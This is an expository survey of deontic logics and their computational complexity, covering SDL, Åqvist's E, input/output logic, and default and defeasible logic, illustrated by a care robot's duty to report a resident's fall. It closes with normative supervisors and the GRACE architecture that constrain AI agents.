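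This form can express the exception, the conflict with other norms and a rule for calling the doctor. The home wanted a single duty that telling either nurse would satisfy. If one answer set contains `ob(tell(ana))` and another contains `ob(tell(ben))`, the robot instead has a choice between two duties, and once it has settled on Ana, telling Ben would count as a breach. The programmer therefore has to write `ob(tell_some_nurse)` and define separately what satisfies it. `ob` also has no logic of its own, so Wright has to add by hand even the rule that whatever is obligatory is permissible.

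Wright's examples contain no deadlines. Akinkunmi and Babalola include them by making each conclusion a record with five entries: the agent, the obligation or prohibition, the situation that gave rise to it, the time allowed relative to that situation, and the name of the norm. In one of their examples, a robot must start sweeping within five minutes after snowfall stops, a duty with the same form as the duty to report a fall. They criticise a simpler notation that records only an action and a deadline, because an earlier action of the same type can discharge a later duty. With that notation, a message about Ada's fall on Monday might count as the report of her fall on Tuesday. Their rules also derive which norm the agent violated and in what situation. The care home could add a rule that obliges the robot to call a doctor when such a violation occurs.

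## Obligations and duties that arise from violations

The care robot's duty to call a doctor, which arises only if it has told no nurse in time, is what logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. Leaving the privacy exception aside, let $f$ stand for "Ada has fallen", $n$ for "the robot tells a nurse in time" and $d$ for "the robot calls a doctor". In propositional logic a designer might write

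$$f \to (n \lor d)$$

A robot that never tells a nurse, and calls a doctor after every fall, satisfies this formula perfectly. The formula treats doing the duty and making up for its violation as equally good, although the home wants the doctor only as a fallback. Splitting the norm in two does not help:

$$f \to n, \qquad (f \land \neg n) \to d$$

The formula $f \to n$ excludes every situation in which Ada has fallen and no nurse hears of it in time. The clause about the doctor therefore follows trivially, and so would "if the robot told no nurse, it must hide Ada's glasses". When the robot does miss the deadline, the facts contradict $f \to n$, and a contradiction entails everything. Plain propositional formulas can describe a situation but cannot also record that it is not as it should be.

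### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) goes back to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. It adds the operator $O$ to propositional logic, with two axioms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{K:}\quad & O(p \to q) \to (Op \to Oq)\\
\text{D:}\quad & \neg(Op \land O\neg p)
\end{aligned}
$$

Axiom K lets a program derive new duties from given ones, and axiom D rules out contradictory duties. A separate rule makes every theorem obligatory. An act is permitted if omitting it is not obligatory.

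In a model of SDL, a relation links each possible world to the worlds that are ideal relative to it, and $Op$ is true at a world if $p$ is true in all of these ideal worlds. D holds because every world has at least one ideal world. The actual world need not be ideal, so $On$ and $\neg n$ can both be true. SDL can therefore represent a violation without contradiction, which propositional logic could not.

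Deciding whether an SDL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the basic modal logic K. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, reports Ladner's proof for K and for the logic T, which adds $Op \to p$. SDL lies between the two and has the same complexity. The difficulty comes from nested obligations, because each ideal world has ideal worlds of its own, and their number can grow exponentially with the depth of nesting. The care robot's norm has no nesting. Sun and Robaldo, in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic*, cite a theorem by Halpern that satisfiability in K and T is only NP-complete when the operators are not nested. The same is true of SDL, because a model then needs only the actual world and at most one ideal world for each obligation in the formula, with at least one ideal world in total.

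SDL can represent a violation, but it often fails when a further duty depends on one. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, found an example in data protection:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them.
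4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The norms on lawful processing and erasure come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and the norm on keeping the data comes from an agreement with the customer. Nothing about the list seems contradictory. With $l$ for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and $e$ for "it erases them", it becomes

$$O\,l, \qquad \neg l \to O\,e, \qquad O(l \to \neg e), \qquad \neg l$$

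By axiom K, $O\,l$ and $O(l \to \neg e)$ yield $O\neg e$, so the company must keep the data. But $\neg l$ and $\neg l \to O\,e$ yield $O\,e$, so the company must also erase the data. Axiom D rules out having both duties, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

Benzmüller and colleagues entered a version with quantifiers into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Its model finder, Nitpick, found no model, and one of its provers derived a contradiction within milliseconds. They then used the system to prove that there was an obligation to kill Mary, who plays no part in any of the norms.

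Dropping axiom D so that duties may conflict makes the theory consistent but useless, because the proof that someone must kill Mary does not use D. $O\,e$ and $O\neg e$ together still give $O(e \land \neg e)$, and since a contradiction entails everything, K then makes every act obligatory.

Rewriting the norm about keeping the data as $l \to O\neg e$ also removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from $\neg l$ alone, as would "if the company has processed the data lawfully, it must sell them". In addition, $O\,l$ and $O\,e$ now imply that in every ideal world the company processed the data lawfully and erased them anyway.

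The care robot runs into the same problem once the home adds the reasonable rule that a robot must not call a doctor if it has told a nurse in time. After a missed deadline, SDL then implies that the robot must both call a doctor and not call one. A duty that follows a violation concerns the best of the remaining worlds, but SDL cannot pick those out because it divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones.

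### Ranking the worlds

Lennart Åqvist's system E replaces the division with a ranking. Its obligations are conditional: $\bigcirc(\psi/\phi)$ means "$\psi$ is obligatory, given $\phi$". A relation $\succeq$ holds between two worlds when one is at least as good as the other. Writing $\|\phi\|$ for the set of worlds where $\phi$ is true, Benzmüller and colleagues give the truth condition as

$$\bigcirc(\psi/\phi) \text{ is true iff } \mathrm{opt}(\|\phi\|) \subseteq \|\psi\|, \quad \text{where } \mathrm{opt}(\|\phi\|) = \{s \in \|\phi\| : s \succeq t \text{ for all } t \in \|\phi\|\}$$

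So $\psi$ is obligatory given $\phi$ if it is true in all the best worlds where $\phi$ is true. For the care robot, once Ada has fallen, the home might rank four worlds like this:

| World | Robot tells a nurse in time | Robot calls a doctor | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | yes | no | 1 |
| $w_2$ | yes | yes | 2 |
| $w_3$ | no | yes | 3 |
| $w_4$ | no | no | 4 |

The best world with a fall is $w_1$, so $\bigcirc(n/f)$ is true, meaning that the robot must tell a nurse. $\bigcirc(\neg d/f \land n)$ is true for the same reason. If the robot has not told a nurse, only $w_3$ and $w_4$ remain, and $w_3$ is the better of the two, so $\bigcirc(d/f \land \neg n)$ is also true. The violation means only that the actual world is $w_3$ or $w_4$, which causes no contradiction. The formula $n \lor d$ is true in both $w_1$ and $w_3$, but $w_1$ ranks above $w_3$.

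E avoids the collapse because it does not let a program strengthen the condition of an obligation. In the table, $\bigcirc(\neg d/f)$ is true, but $\bigcirc(\neg d/f \land \neg n)$ is false. Benzmüller and colleagues defined E inside higher-order logic and reran the data-protection example in it. Nitpick found a model of the norms and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary. The provers' search for a contradiction timed out, which alone would not have shown whether the norms were consistent.

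This protection has a cost. Suppose the robot also knows that it is Tuesday. From $\bigcirc(d/f \land \neg n)$ it cannot derive that it must call a doctor given a fall, no report and a Tuesday, because that would strengthen the condition. Benzmüller and colleagues confirmed in Isabelle/HOL that a transitive ranking permits a weaker form of the step:

$$\big(\bigcirc(\psi/\phi) \land \neg\bigcirc(\neg\xi/\phi)\big) \to \bigcirc(\psi/\phi \land \xi)$$

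The robot may add "it is Tuesday" to the condition if there is no obligation for it to be some other day. Any nurse would take that for granted, but the program needs it as a premise, along with a similar premise for every other irrelevant fact.

E also fails to handle two norms that conflict under exactly the same condition. If $\bigcirc(n/\phi)$ and $\bigcirc(\neg n/\phi)$ are both true, then $\phi$ has no best worlds, and everything is obligatory given $\phi$, including killing Mary. The conflict does not make everything obligatory under other conditions. Åqvist's stronger system F excludes such conflicts by requiring best worlds for every condition that is true in at least one world.

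The robot's duties also depend on how "best" is defined. Suppose the home has not said whether telling Ana is better or worse than telling Ben. Then neither world is at least as good as the other, so no world is optimal and everything is again obligatory. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, instead uses maximal worlds, to which no other world is strictly preferable. The world where the robot tells Ana and the world where it tells Ben are both maximal, so the robot has one duty, to tell Ana or Ben. This is what the home wanted and what no Horn theory could express. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) notes that every optimal world is maximal, but not the other way round.

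### Whether the better logic costs more

Xavier Parent proved that E is decidable, and *Dyadic obligations* (2024) uses a proof calculus to give an alternative proof and a complexity result. Rozplokhas then showed that deciding whether a formula is a theorem is coNP-complete in E and in three stronger systems, which place more conditions on the ranking. The best earlier upper bound for F was exponentially higher.

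The proof turns any model in which a formula is false, even an infinite one, into a small model in which it is still false. Rozplokhas keeps one world where the formula is false and, for each obligation that is false in the model, one best world that breaks it. Removing the other worlds could make a world best that wasn't best before. To prevent this, the construction adds better worlds above each world it has kept, one for every condition in the formula that some better world satisfied in the original model. The added worlds also need better worlds above them. E allows circular rankings, so three copies of a single collection of worlds, each ranked above the next in a circle, complete the model. The model's size grows at most with the square of the formula's length, so every non-theorem has a small counterexample. A program can translate the search for one into propositional logic and run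 an ordinary solver on it.

E is in a lower complexity class than SDL, even though it handles violations and SDL does not. This goes against the trade-off that Levesque and Brachman described, but the difference comes from how the two logics treat nested obligations. In E an obligation is either true at all worlds of a model or false at all of them, so nesting adds nothing. In SDL obligations can differ from world to world, which makes theorems with nested obligations harder to decide. Without nesting, deciding theorems is coNP-complete in SDL too, as it is in propositional logic. It is therefore fairer to say that E's ranking of worlds adds no complexity by this measure. Using E does, however, require the designer to write many premises about details such as whether it is Tuesday.

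### Norms as rules without truth values

SDL and E both treat "the robot must tell a nurse" as a statement that is true or false. Many philosophers object that a norm is neither true nor false, although an agent can comply with it or violate it. If so, it is unclear how one norm can follow from another, a problem known as Jørgensen's dilemma.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, sidesteps the problem. It writes a norm as a pair $(a, x)$, read "given $a$, $x$ is obligatory", where $a$ and $x$ are ordinary propositional formulas. The pair works as a rule that takes facts in and gives obligations out. In the simplest system, a set of norms $N$ and a set of facts $A$ produce

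$$\mathit{out}_1(N, A) = \mathit{Cn}(N(\mathit{Cn}(A)))$$

where $\mathit{Cn}$ gives all the classical consequences of a set. A program works out what follows from the facts, collects the obligation from each norm whose condition is among the results, and works out what follows from those obligations.

The same systems can be set out as rules for deriving new pairs:

| Rule | From | Derive |
|---|---|---|
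| SI | $(a, x)$, where $b$ entails $a$ | $(b, x)$ |
| WO | $(a, x)$, where $x$ entails $y$ | $(a, y)$ |
| AND | $(a, x)$ and $(a, y)$ | $(a, x \land y)$ |
| OR | $(a, x)$ and $(b, x)$ | $(a \lor b, x)$ |
| CT | $(a, x)$ and $(a \land x, y)$ | $(a, y)$ |

SI, WO and AND make up $\mathit{out}_1$. Adding OR gives $\mathit{out}_2$, adding CT gives $\mathit{out}_3$, and adding both gives $\mathit{out}_4$.

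Take the room that Ada and Bert share, where the robot knows only that one of them has fallen. The norms are $(\mathit{ada}, \mathit{nurse})$, $(\mathit{bert}, \mathit{nurse})$ and $(\mathit{nurse}, \mathit{stay})$: either fall calls for telling a nurse, and a robot that has told a nurse must stay in the room. In $\mathit{out}_4$ the derivation runs:

1. $(\mathit{ada} \lor \mathit{bert}, \mathit{nurse})$, by OR from the norms about Ada and Bert
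2. $((\mathit{ada} \lor \mathit{bert}) \land \mathit{nurse}, \mathit{stay})$, by SI from the norm about staying
3. $(\mathit{ada} \lor \mathit{bert}, \mathit{stay})$, by CT from lines 1 and 2

In $\mathit{out}_1$ the robot would have neither duty, because it can establish neither that Ada fell nor that Bert did. This result would be wrong for the robot but right for the defendant with two unproved crimes. A designer can choose between the two readings by including or omitting OR, but only for a whole set of norms at once.

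CT raises a different issue because it assumes that the robot does its duty. Suppose the robot has the norms $(f, n)$, $(f \land n, \neg d)$ and $(f \land \neg n, d)$, and misses the deadline. CT combines the first two norms into $(f, \neg d)$, which SI extends to $(f \land \neg n, \neg d)$. Together with the third norm, this again requires the robot both to call a doctor and not to call one.

Makinson and van der Torre solve this by setting norms aside. Their constrained input/output logic selects the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Any set that contains $(f, n)$ outputs $n$, which contradicts the fact that no nurse heard in time. The other two norms remain and output $d$, so the robot must call a doctor. This also holds on a Tuesday, because SI is still available.

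Sometimes there are several largest consistent sets of norms. In an example that Sun and Robaldo repeat, a host who invites Alice to dinner must invite Bob, one who invites Bob must invite Carol, and one who invites Carol must not invite Alice. If Alice has an invitation, dropping any one of the three norms restores consistency. A credulous reasoner accepts every duty that at least one largest set supports, and so must invite Bob and Carol. A sceptical reasoner accepts only duties that all the largest sets support, and so need not invite anybody else.

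### The cost of setting norms aside

For the unconstrained systems, Sun and Robaldo proved that deciding whether something is obligatory is coNP-complete in $\mathit{out}_1$, $\mathit{out}_2$ and $\mathit{out}_4$, but left the exact complexity for $\mathit{out}_3$ open. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023) shows that the problem is coNP-complete in all four systems.

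Their proof also reintroduces possible worlds into a logic designed to avoid them. If a duty does not follow, there is a small countermodel with one output world, where every duty that applies is fulfilled, and one or more input worlds, which are possible states of the real world. One input world is enough in $\mathit{out}_2$ and $\mathit{out}_4$, while $\mathit{out}_1$ and $\mathit{out}_3$ need at most one more than the number of norms. A program can search for such a model by giving each world its own copy of every propositional letter. For 40 norms that use 100 letters in total, this takes 200 letters in $\mathit{out}_2$ and $\mathit{out}_4$, and at most 4,200 in $\mathit{out}_1$ and $\mathit{out}_3$.

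Constrained output is harder because a program has to choose among sets of norms as well as check each one. Sun and Robaldo place both the credulous and the sceptical question among the hardest problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Handling violations therefore adds computation in input/output logic, which keeps SI and must then search for norms to set aside. E avoids this search by giving up SI.

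Ranking the norms by priority need not increase this complexity. Sun (2016), in *Logic and Games of Norms*, proves that the sceptical question for $\mathit{out}_1$ stays at the second level when the priorities put all norms in a single order, with ties allowed. Sun places a version of deontic default logic, which treats norms as rules with exceptions, at the third level. The proof that it is that hard does not work as written, because it gives all the norms equal priority, which makes the answer to the translated question always no. Sun's argument that the logic is no harder than the third level does not depend on this step.

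Sun also finds that, in $\mathit{out}_1$ and $\mathit{out}_3$, deciding what is obligatory takes polynomial time if the formulas contain only "and" or only "or". Mixing the two makes the problem coNP-complete again. The robot's duty to call a doctor fits the "and" fragment if the designer replaces $\neg n$ with a letter for "the deadline has passed without a report". Horn rules need the same replacement. But the polynomial-time procedure covers only unconstrained output, so it does not determine which norms to set aside after a violation.

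### Who brought it about

None of these logics has an operator for who does what. Suppose that $n$ means "a nurse learns of the fall in time", and that Bert shouts for Ana while the robot does nothing. Then $n$ is true, and the robot appears to have done its duty. Logics of agency, which philosophers call STIT logics, add an operator for "agent $i$ sees to it that".

In a STIT model, each agent has a set of choices at each moment. A choice narrows the possible futures without fixing one. The robot sees to it that a nurse learns of the fall if this happens in every future compatible with the robot's choice. A stricter version, deliberative STIT, also requires that the outcome was not already inevitable. A designer can use this operator to require the robot itself to act, and an investigator can use it to ask whether the robot had a choice that would have guaranteed the outcome. John Horty's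 deontic STIT logic combines such an operator with a ranking of outcomes.

Some outcomes depend on several agents. Suppose a message reaches a nurse only if the robot sends it and the switchboard operator forwards it. If both fail to act, a logic that considers agents one at a time can express only that neither could have ensured delivery alone. Adding a logical operator for groups makes it possible to express that the two could have ensured it together.

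Satisfiability becomes much harder to decide as agents and group operators are added. In *Alternative Axiomatics and Complexity of Deliberative STIT Theories* (2008), Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard show that, without operators for time, it is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose yes answers can be checked using evidence of up to exponential length. STIT requires every combination of the agents' choices to be possible, so adding one alternative action can mean adding many more futures to the model. In *Properties of Logics of Individual and Group Agency* (2008), Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that satisfiability with operators for arbitrary groups is undecidable for three or more agents. Stenseke reports a later proof, by Schwarzentruber and Semmling, that a fragment used to build deontic STIT is also undecidable.

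Representing time in the logic adds a practical obstacle. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a master's thesis by Meder that implemented a temporal STIT logic in Isabelle/HOL. The model finders returned no results because the logic needs infinite models and they search only for finite ones.

A care home can limit the computation needed by modelling the robot as the only agent and everybody else as part of its surroundings. The program can then determine whether the robot could have made sure that a nurse knew. But if the message got lost between the robot and the switchboard, the program cannot represent the failure as one shared by both.

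## Exceptions and priorities between norms

The care robot need not report a fall if the resident is unhurt and has asked for privacy. Let $t$ again stand for "the robot must tell a nurse about Ada". If the home states the duty and the exception separately in classical logic, as $f \to t$ and $(u \land p) \to \neg t$, they contradict each other when Ada falls ($f$), is unhurt ($u$) and has asked for privacy ($p$). The designer therefore has to write the exception into the duty itself, as $(f \land \neg(u \land p)) \to t$.

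Suppose the home then decides that no report is due if a nurse saw the fall ($s$) or if it was part of a physiotherapy exercise ($e$). The norm becomes

$$(f \land \neg(u \land p) \land \neg s \land \neg e) \to t$$

Whenever a new norm can conflict with an old one, someone has to revise the old one. With 40 norms, there are 780 pairs to consider. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, for example if the home wants to disregard privacy requests from confused residents. The robot also has to prove that no listed exception applies before it can derive the duty.

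With negation as failure, a robot can apply a rule without proving that no exception holds, but the designer must still write into each rule what can block it. Default logic and defeasible logic both build "normally" into the logic itself, but they differ greatly in how much computation they require.

### Default logic

Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, keeps classical logic for the facts and adds rules that apply unless something speaks against them. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, write such a rule, called a default, as

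$$\frac{B : C_1, \dots, C_n}{D}$$

It means that if $B$ is proved, $D$ follows, as long as none of $\neg C_1, \dots, \neg C_n$ is provable. The home's two norms become

$$\frac{f : t}{t} \qquad\qquad \frac{u \land p : \neg t}{\neg t}$$

An extension is a set of conclusions that a reasoner may hold. The test for an extension resembles the test for an answer set. A program guesses a set $E$, starts from the facts, and applies every default whose condition it has derived and whose $C_i$ are each consistent with $E$. If the results and their classical consequences are exactly $E$, then $E$ is an extension. If the robot's facts include only the fall, there is one extension, and it contains $t$. If they also include that Ada is unhurt and has asked for privacy, there are two extensions, one with $t$ and one with $\neg t$.

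A sceptical reasoner, which accepts only conclusions that hold in all extensions, draws no conclusion about the report. A credulous one can accept either answer. Piazza and Sabatini argue that reasoning with norms has to be credulous, because scepticism discards viable obligations too early. The robot's situation partly supports their argument, because if the robot draws no conclusion and therefore does nothing, it has in effect chosen silence, one of the two options in dispute. But credulity gives it no reason to prefer either option.

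The designer can settle the conflict by changing the first default to

$$\frac{f : t \land \neg(u \land p)}{t}$$

The robot can now derive the duty from the fall alone, and the duty lapses when the exception applies. However, the exception is again written into the rule, so the list of exceptions will grow as before. The philosopher John Horty's version of default logic avoids this by adding a priority order, so the designer can rank the second default above the first without editing either.

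Some sets of defaults have no extension. Piazza and Sabatini give three defaults that block one another in a circle: conclude $p$ unless $q$, conclude $q$ unless $r$, and conclude $r$ unless $p$. If a reasoner accepts $p$ alone, nothing blocks $q$, and $q$ then removes the basis for $p$. Every other guess fails in a similar way. They use Witold Łukaszewicz's variant of default logic, in which a reasoner may not apply a default that undermines one already applied. This gives three extensions, each containing one of $p$, $q$ and $r$.

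Sceptical reasoning in default logic means deciding whether a conclusion holds in every extension. Maher reports in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that this problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even for very simple classes of defaults. A program has to search for an extension that lacks the conclusion and check which defaults are consistent with each candidate. If the facts are literals and the defaults are Horn rules, the consistency checks become easy, but the program still has to search and the problem is still coNP-hard.

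### Defeasible logic

Donald Nute's defeasible logic restricts what a designer can write. A theory consists of five kinds of element:

| Element | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | $\mathit{thud}$ | beyond dispute |
| Strict rule | $\mathit{bleeding} \to \mathit{hurt}$ | conclusion is as certain as the conditions |
| Defeasible rule | $\mathit{thud} \Rightarrow \mathit{fallen}$ | conclusion follows unless something defeats it |
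| Defeater | $\mathit{sensorFault} \leadsto \neg\mathit{fallen}$ | blocks a conclusion but supports none |
| Superiority | $r_2 > r_1$ | $r_2$ wins if the two rules conflict |

A sensor fault is a reason to doubt that Ada fell, but no evidence that she didn't. The superiority relation must contain no cycles, and it matters only between rules with opposite conclusions. The privacy exception becomes

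$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1:\;& \mathit{fallen} \Rightarrow \mathit{report}\\
r_2:\;& \mathit{unhurt}, \mathit{privacy} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{report}\\
& r_2 > r_1
\end{aligned}
$$

Neither rule refers to the other. To disregard requests from confused residents, the home adds $r_3: \mathit{fallen}, \mathit{confused} \Rightarrow \mathit{report}$ with $r_3 > r_2$, without changing the first two rules.

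Each conclusion carries one of four tags. $+\Delta q$ means that $q$ follows from facts and strict rules alone, and $-\Delta q$ means that the logic has established that it does not. $+\partial q$ and $-\partial q$ are the corresponding tags for defeasible proof. Write $\sim\! q$ for the opposite of $q$. Then $+\partial q$ holds if $+\Delta q$ does, or if all of these conditions are met:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for $q$ has only conditions tagged $+\partial$.
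2. $-\Delta\! \sim\! q$ holds.
3. Every rule for $\sim\! q$ either has a condition tagged $-\partial$, or is weaker than some rule for $q$ whose conditions are all tagged $+\partial$.

The conditions for $-\partial q$ negate those for $+\partial q$. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ both apply and the home has not ranked them, each blocks the other, and the robot derives neither $\mathit{report}$ nor $\neg\mathit{report}$. Default logic would produce two extensions to choose from.

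Under the third condition, several rules can together override the opposing rules, even if no single rule overrides them all. Maher's example is the platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur suggest that it is a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill suggest that it isn't. If the monotreme rule overrides the egg rule and the fur rule overrides the bill rule, it follows that the platypus is a mammal.

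### Maher's algorithm on the privacy exception

Maher's algorithm first rewrites the theory so that it contains no priorities or defeaters. For the privacy exception, one new letter per rule is enough. Let $o_1$ mean "$r_1$ is overruled" and $o_2$ mean "$r_2$ is overruled". The rewritten theory is

$$
\begin{aligned}
a:\;& \mathit{fallen} \Rightarrow \neg o_1 & \qquad b:\;& \neg o_1 \Rightarrow \mathit{report}\\
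c:\;& \mathit{unhurt}, \mathit{privacy} \Rightarrow \neg o_2 & d:\;& \neg o_2 \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{report}\\
e:\;& \neg o_2 \Rightarrow o_1
\end{aligned}
$$

Rule $e$ replaces the priority: if $r_2$ is in force, that counts against $r_1$. The algorithm then simplifies the rules step by step. It deletes proved literals from their conditions, and deletes any rule with a condition that it has shown to be unprovable. A literal has support once a rule for it has no conditions left. With the facts $\mathit{fallen}$, $\mathit{unhurt}$ and $\mathit{privacy}$, the run goes as follows:

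1. The algorithm deletes the three facts from $a$ and $c$, which gives $\neg o_1$ and $\neg o_2$ support.
2. No rule supports $o_2$, so $\neg o_2$ is proved. Deleting it from $d$ and $e$ gives $\neg\mathit{report}$ and $o_1$ support.
3. Both $o_1$ and $\neg o_1$ now have support, so neither is provable. The algorithm deletes $b$, which depends on $\neg o_1$.
4. No rule for $\mathit{report}$ remains, so $\neg\mathit{report}$ is proved.

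If the robot knows only of the fall, $\mathit{unhurt}$ and $\mathit{privacy}$ are unprovable from the start. The algorithm deletes $c$, then $d$ and $e$. Nothing now opposes $\neg o_1$, so the algorithm proves it, and $\mathit{report}$ follows without a proof that the exception is absent.

The five rules contain 11 occurrences of literals. The algorithm deletes each occurrence at most once, and linked lists let it find the next one without searching. Since the rewriting lengthens a theory by at most a constant factor, the total time is linear in the size of the original. Maher compares the method to Dowling and Gallier's method for Horn clauses, with a parallel process for negative conclusions. An implementation called Delores handled large theories very quickly if they needed no rewriting, but the rewriting added a large constant factor.

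### What the restrictions cost

The speed depends on the form of the rules. Every conclusion is a single literal, so a rule cannot conclude "tell Ana or tell Ben". The only rules that can conflict with a rule for $\mathit{report}$ are therefore those for $\neg\mathit{report}$, and a program can list them in advance. Facts are literals too, so the robot cannot record that Ada or Bert has fallen in the room they share without recording which one. The logic also never reasons by cases. The two rules "if Ada is hurt, report" and "if Ada is not hurt, report" yield no report until the robot can derive one of the conditions.

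The logic also doesn't detect conflicts between duties that aren't each other's negation. Suppose one rule requires the robot to stay with Ada and another requires it to fetch a nurse from downstairs. The logic derives both duties, so the designer has to add rules stating that each counts against the other.

Circular rules cause a less visible failure. From the single rule $p \to p$, the logic can establish neither $p$ nor that $p$ is unprovable. Suppose the home has rules for inferring that Ada is unhurt if she is calm, and calm if she is unhurt. If she falls after asking for privacy, the robot can neither prove $\mathit{unhurt}$ nor show that it is unprovable. Rule $r_2$ therefore remains a possible objection, and the robot never derives its duty to report. A variant of the logic treats such loops as failed proofs. Maher expects it to run in quadratic time, which would easily be fast enough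 for a care home.

Rules with variables stand for all their instances, so the linear bound applies to the grounded theory. With forty residents, $r_1$ and $r_2$ become 80 rules. A program that copies the priority to every pair of instances also produces 1,600 priority statements, but only the 40 that compare rules about the same resident have any effect. Maher reports that inference in full first-order defeasible logic is only semi-decidable.

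### Weak and strong permission

In the theory above, $\neg\mathit{report}$ means that no report is due, but it doesn't specify whether the robot may report the fall anyway. Deontic logicians long defined permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, $Pa \equiv \neg O\neg a$. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) separate two kinds of permission that this definition doesn't distinguish, in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*. An act is weakly permitted if no prohibition of it can be derived. It is strongly permitted if some norm explicitly permits it, as when a sign bars everyone except authorised staff from a building site.

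Their logic marks rules as obligations ($\Rightarrow_O$) or permissions ($\Rightarrow_P$). The home can therefore state its exception in two ways, each ranked above the duty to tell:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{unhurt}, \mathit{privacy} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{tell}\\
&\mathit{unhurt}, \mathit{privacy} \Rightarrow_P \neg\mathit{tell}
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the $\Rightarrow_O$ version, the robot must keep quiet. Under the $\Rightarrow_P$ version, it has a strong permission to keep quiet and a weak permission to tell. The original wording, "must tell ... unless", only removes the duty, so it fits the permission better. Governatori and colleagues make the same point about a sign that permits U-turns at traffic lights. If a designer encodes the sign as a stronger obligation, drivers must make a U-turn. A defeater, $\leadsto_O$, can also express a strong permission, since it blocks the prohibition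 without creating a duty.

The logic can also rank alternatives within one rule. For example, $\mathit{fallen} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{tellNurse} \otimes \mathit{callDoctor}$ makes calling a doctor obligatory if the robot fails to tell a nurse, which covers the contrary-to-duty part of the norm. Permissions have a similar list, but because a permission cannot be violated, the next one takes effect when the first act turns out to be prohibited. Governatori and colleagues show that the whole system, including both kinds of permission, still has linear complexity.

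### Permission from an unresolved conflict

Suppose the home has not ranked its norm to report falls against its norm not to disturb nurses during the medication round. If Ada falls during the round, defeasible logic derives neither obligation, so reporting the fall and keeping quiet are both weakly permitted. Governatori (2024) proves in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* that three standard ways of interpreting rules do not give this result.

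Stable semantics uses answer sets. The conflict produces two of them:

| | Obligation | Weak permission |
|---|---|---|
| Answer set 1 | tell | tell |
| Answer set 2 | keep quiet | keep quiet |

The two have nothing in common, so a sceptical reasoner derives no obligation and no weak permission. Yet by definition, silence should be weakly permitted whenever no duty to tell is derived. Well-founded semantics allows a third truth value, "undefined", and gives it to both obligations and both weak permissions. Grounded semantics accepts an argument only if accepted arguments counter every attack on it. The arguments for the two obligations attack each other, and each also attacks the argument for one of the weak permissions, so no argument is free from attack and none is accepted.

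The mismatch arises because "not obligatory" is tested within each model, whereas the sceptical reasoner's failure to derive the obligation can be seen only by comparing all the models. In defeasible logic, $-\partial$ records that failure as a result that other rules can use.

Governatori illustrates the practical effect with the rescue ship Sea Watch 3. In 2019 the ship had a duty to help vessels in distress, but an Italian decree banned it from rescuing migrants in certain waters. In Governatori's version of maritime law, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. The ship therefore breaks the law by staying if the unresolved conflict creates a weak permission not to assist, but may stay otherwise. An Italian tribunal later ruled that maritime law prevailed.

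Governatori concludes that approaches based on these semantics cannot properly model full deontic reasoning. The theorems support this only if a deadlock between duties should produce permissions, and Governatori acknowledges the alternative of drawing no conclusion from the conflict. Drawing no conclusion is sometimes safer for a robot. Suppose the home had a rule that a robot permitted to keep quiet about a fall must leave the room. If deadlocks produced permissions, a deadlock over the medication round would permit the robot to keep quiet, and the rule would then send it away while Ada was still on the floor.

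### Priorities in use

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori built a normative supervisor on defeasible deontic logic. It oversees a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation into facts, derives which actions comply with the norms, and lets the agent choose among those. They demonstrated it on a "vegan" game of Pac-Man, in which the agent must not eat ghosts. Because the supervisor must reason at every move, a fast logic matters more here than in a program that gives occasional legal advice.

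Bhuiyan and colleagues used the same family of logics to encode Queensland's overtaking rules for automated vehicles. Traffic law suits these logics well because its rules are often prohibitions with exceptions. For instance, a driver must not overtake on the left unless the vehicle ahead is signalling and turning right.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) objects that rule-based systems such as Neufeld's need a complete set of rules from the start. Its architecture, GRACE, lets people add rules and priorities case by case. A moral module uses Horty's default logic to work out which types of action are permissible. The underlying AI agent then proposes a specific action meant to fit one of those types, and a guard blocks the proposal if it doesn't.

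Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with two default rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's wishes, and ranks the second higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the data rule applies, because the message reveals a location, so the assistant keeps the location private and takes no action. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger. The moral module then adds a default rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the data rule, the only one that applied in this case.

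The next message is the same, except that the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting now conflicts with the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked those two defaults, so the moral module permits both courses and the underlying agent decides. In the example, the agent calls for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. Doing nothing would also have complied, since it follows the patient's wish. The adviser's correction fixed the first case but left a very similar one, with a life at stake, to the agent that the architecture was meant to constrain.

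Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but leave measuring the lost performance and added computation to future work. They describe the underlying logic as tractable. Reasoning with three defaults takes negligible computation, but Horty's logic without priorities reduces to a form of Reiter's default logic, so the general problem remains as hard as it is for Reiter's.

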